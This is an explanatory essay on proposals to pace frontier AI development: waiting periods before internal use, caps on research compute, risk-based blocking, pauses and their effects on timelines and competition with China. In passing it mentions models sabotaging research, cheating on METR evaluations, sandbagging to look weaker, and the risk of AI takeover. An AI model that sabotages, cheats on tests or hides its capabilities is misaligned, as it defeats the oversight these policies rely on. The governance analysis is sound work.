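Research continues during a waiting period because the developer still has its older model. Suppose a company does research at twice its unaided speed with the older model and at three times that speed with the new one. During a 75-day wait, it would do the equivalent of 150 days of unaided research with the older model, compared with 225 if it had the new one. Making up the 75-day difference would take 25 days with the new model, so the 75-day wait would put the company 25 days behind schedule.

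In general,

delay = length of wait × (1 − speed with old model / speed with new model)

| Old model | New model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.2x | 1 day | 7 days |
| 2x | 3x | 5 days | 25 days |
| 2x | 10x | 11 days | 60 days |

A developer gives up little by waiting when the new model is only slightly better, and a lot when it is much better. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of limits on which models may do research. People who doubt that AI will speed up research dramatically have little reason to object, since if they are right the limits will hardly matter.

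Delays from successive generations add up, so five steps like the one from 2x to 3x, each with a 75-day wait, would put the company 125 days behind. A fixed wait also matters more as generations get closer together. If a company finished a stronger model every month, a 75-day wait would always leave two or three newer models unused.

Lifland reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

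| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The later milestones move further because a developer goes through more waits before reaching them. Lifland's figures are the middle of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait stays in force the whole time AI is taking over research. Gould and Bostock's similar results do not independently support Lifland's, since both depend on the same model.

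The six-week pretraining delay has much less effect. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued the research that improves such runs.

### Deciding when the clock starts

A developer could weaken a waiting period without openly breaking it. It could split a large improvement into several small ones, so that no single model was "significantly" more capable than the last. It could describe capability research as safety work, or train a small model on the new model's answers and use the small model instead.

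*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum wait before a developer can deploy a new model internally. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The minimum wait might start at ten days and rise to 90. The rule would apply to a whole family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because the comparison would not reset with each update, it would be harder for a developer to avoid the wait by splitting a large capability gain into small updates.

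An auditor could release one version early in an emergency, for example if the developer needed it to stop a harmful model. The developer could keep training during the wait. Annawang considered banning this but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

The hash identifies the model that is waiting, but it doesn't show which models are running on the company's machines. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every proposal, including a waiting period, needs a full account of a developer's computing power. Auditors would have to check that no machine was secretly running a restricted model, and that the company wasn't doing the research outside with a released model, its own or a competitor's, and bringing the results back in.

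### Limits on research compute

A public account of computing power could also support a direct limit on it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job on its machines, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. On the proposal's website, they suggest publishing a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says are not capability research. Competitors and the public could then look for mislabelled work.

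In their example, capability research uses 64% of a company's computing power before the limit and 19% afterwards. Most of the difference goes to serving customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, so the company could earn money from the machines it took off research.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% compute cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This is far longer than the estimated delays from a 60-to-90-day waiting period, which takes away only the newest model, while a cap reduces the computing power available for experiments, training and running AI researchers. Larsen and Dean still think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

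The main weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as capability research, which is hard when, for example, a better way to make a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Companies could also hide machines or rent them under another name. Dean and Larsen think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using its full allowance of 15% could be using 21%, or 1.4 times the allowance.

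The AI Futures Project's August proposal tries to avoid the classification problem. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. They would also have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, so a company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The project would therefore start with a much lower safety share, such as 5%, and adjust the rules before raising it.

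elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine a cap with a waiting period, setting aside whether this is politically feasible. The cap slows research at once, and the wait has more effect later, when each new model can speed up research more.

A California bill, SB 27, would impose a compute cap and a waiting period from 1 April 2027. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026. It would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development, but it doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

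Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but point out a serious loophole, which is that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations. With better algorithms, a company can probably now train a new model below that threshold that outperforms the older, larger models it could use after a wait of several months. It could use the smaller model for research immediately. The bill also wouldn't require independent checks of companies' compute reports until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins. Lifland and colleagues have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they are not neutral, but they are criticizing a bill they want to pass.

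### Blocking models by capability or risk

A cap applies whether or not a company's models are dangerous. Amodei's last principle and OpenAI's proposal would instead depend on what a model can do and how good its safeguards are. A developer with excellent safeguards could keep going, and one that caught its model sabotaging research would have to stop.

This is closer to what people care about, but someone has to measure both capability and safety. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Under a legal threshold of 40 hours, METR's way of counting would have decided whether OpenAI could use the model. Companies would also have a reason to make their models look weaker. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on research tasks, to see whether it had been holding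 back, and by searching the company's records.

In August, the project's preferred long-term system was a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The government would use a weighted average of risk estimates from several outside assessors. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The choice of assessors could determine the result. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the average is about 2% and the company has to stop. Without the 5% estimate, the average is 0.55% and the company can continue. Lifland has since argued that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes like this, and prefers compute caps for now. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust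 companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

A government could also misuse that power by using a disputed risk estimate to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute cap applies equally to every frontier company. The reasons for the June order on Fable 5 are unpublished, which shows why Amodei wants a well-defined process for such decisions.

### A full pause

A pause is easier to check than the other options because auditors don't have to measure risk or decide which models are new. In the AI Futures Project's version, companies could use their computing power only for customers and would leave any spare machines idle. They could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data beforehand, and their staff could look for cheaper ways to run existing models.

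The project originally saw a pause as a stopgap until other limits were ready. Lifland more recently called for an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of progress as circumstances change, but says nobody yet knows what that would mean in practice.

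### What the extra time could be used for

Testers gain more time from a waiting period than researchers lose. In the example with the 75-day wait, the company falls only 25 days behind, but testers could examine the new model for all 75 days before it starts working on its successor. That testing time may be more valuable for supervision than the delay itself.

Fourteen days contain ten working days, which is enough for a first round of tests like SecureBio's on GPT-6.2 Astra but not for the full 30-working-day process of testing, fixing and retesting. A 60-day wait would fit that process with more than two weeks to spare. Even 90 days would not be enough to build another test like AISI's hardest cyber range, which took five months.

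Safety research needs more time. If successive steps of research take two months each, the longer waiting period allows about one more step before AI fully automates AI research, and a year-long delay allows six more. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not achieve that.

Anthropic used its pretraining delay partly for security. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It could have done much of this without the delay. The delay matters because the next model won't start pretraining until January, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

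The economist Li Gan modelled whether safety research needs a slowdown or only more computing power (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). In the model, this power can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

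This is a reasonable challenge to proposals that slow research but don't require more safety work. However, the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it can't test a pause of many years. It also assumes that computing power produces safety knowledge, though more of it does little to speed up work limited by human judgement or long experiments.

### Too little, too late?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if Anthropic can still stop its AI for another six generations, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Häggström calls this estimate optimistic because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If research continued during the waits and each new model raised research speed by half, as in the step from 2x to 3x, the total delay would be 28 days.

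Lifland, who also wants a much longer delay, is more positive about the 14-day wait, calling it "non-negligible" and saying it gives Anthropic practice with a method it may need later. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time. The pretraining delay is harder to judge. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. A verified account of Anthropic's computing power could help settle this.

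Häggström's larger complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless its competitors do. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, defends that choice with a hypothetical in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. In that case, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone, unless its example persuaded the others to slow down too.

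How likely Anthropic would have to be to persuade the others depends heavily on the assumed chances of success. If a general slowdown had a 95% chance of going well and Anthropic's own chance of success were 80%, stopping would be the better choice only if it persuaded the others at least 57% of the time. If Anthropic's own chance were 65%, persuading them 14% of the time would be enough. Someone who doubts that Anthropic is much safer than its competitors should therefore be much more willing to see it stop.

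Anthropic's decision to continue also affects its competitors. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because recruits and customers want them. This works best if Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that even the "top" is "woefully inadequate".

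### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. In September, he had told AI companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies instead of government approval. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

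Some parts of Amodei's plan are more open to this charge than others. Large companies can more easily afford audits and mandatory tests, although the rules would apply only at or near the frontier. A waiting period hurts the company with the strongest model more than competitors that are catching up, so market leaders would have little self-interested reason to propose one.

Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a new law, and Anthropic has done so to a small extent. But a company that waits 90 days while its competitors don't wait gives up part of its lead, so it might support a longer wait for everyone than it would accept alone. Amodei also wants to keep liability, and would not exempt companies that comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient. Courts usually award damages after the harm is done, and no company could pay the damages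 from a large enough catastrophe.

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down also risk violating antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to hold back their products because such deals usually hurt customers. The risk is greatest for informal agreements, which are also the easiest to break. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells AI companies to stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Anthropic's waiting period doesn't depend on a deal with other companies, and a law that applied to every frontier company would make a private deal unnecessary.

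### Losing the lead to China

Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The longer waiting period would use up about two months of that lead before AI research was fully automated, and perhaps five months by the later milestone. A one-year delay could use up all of it. This is why Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years requires an agreement with China.

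Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's more important advantage is in chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good.

Larsen and Dean's example would use up almost exactly that advantage. Cutting capability research from 64% of computing power to 19% leaves an American company with about 30% of its former research compute. If its Chinese competitor started with 3.5 times less computing power and kept using 64% of it for research, the two would progress at about the same speed. Under a 15% cap, the American company would be about 10% slower. So a cap of this size need not give China a large advantage in speed, but the American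 company would no longer be pulling ahead.

A slowdown could also help protect the American lead over China. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, and could steal the models themselves. If American companies developed stronger models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy in the meantime, and American companies would have more time to improve their security. Parrack adds that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months by rushing, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

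The argument depends on China continuing to have far fewer chips. Export controls could fail, or China could pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. A law could let regulators raise the cap if China began to catch up.

### A surge when the limits end

If a delay prevents a company from starting a training run while its researchers keep finding better algorithms, the next run will use all of those improvements at once. Lifland calls this a "software overhang".

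The faster AI research becomes, the less time a developer loses by postponing a training run. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a training run normally takes 90 days. After a six-week delay, the developer can get the same result in 79 days, which recovers 11 of the 42 days it lost. If algorithms instead become three times as efficient every four months, the run takes 62 days and the developer recovers 28. This helps to explain why Lifland expects so little from Anthropic's pretraining delay.

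A waiting period leaves a smaller stockpile of discoveries, because researchers with a weaker model make fewer of them. Research speeds up when the wait ends, but only to the speed it would have reached earlier. A compute cap also slows discovery, so it avoids much of the software overhang, but it can create a hardware overhang. Data centres built during the cap would serve customers, and the company could switch them to research as soon as the cap ended. If a company's computing power doubled during a year in which research was capped at 15% of it, a return to 64% would immediately give researchers more than eight times as much computing power.

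Regulators could raise the cap in steps, perhaps to 25% and then 40%, and check after each step that safety work was keeping up. That would work only if they controlled when the cap ended. If a court struck down the law, all the machines it had kept out of research could go back to it at once.
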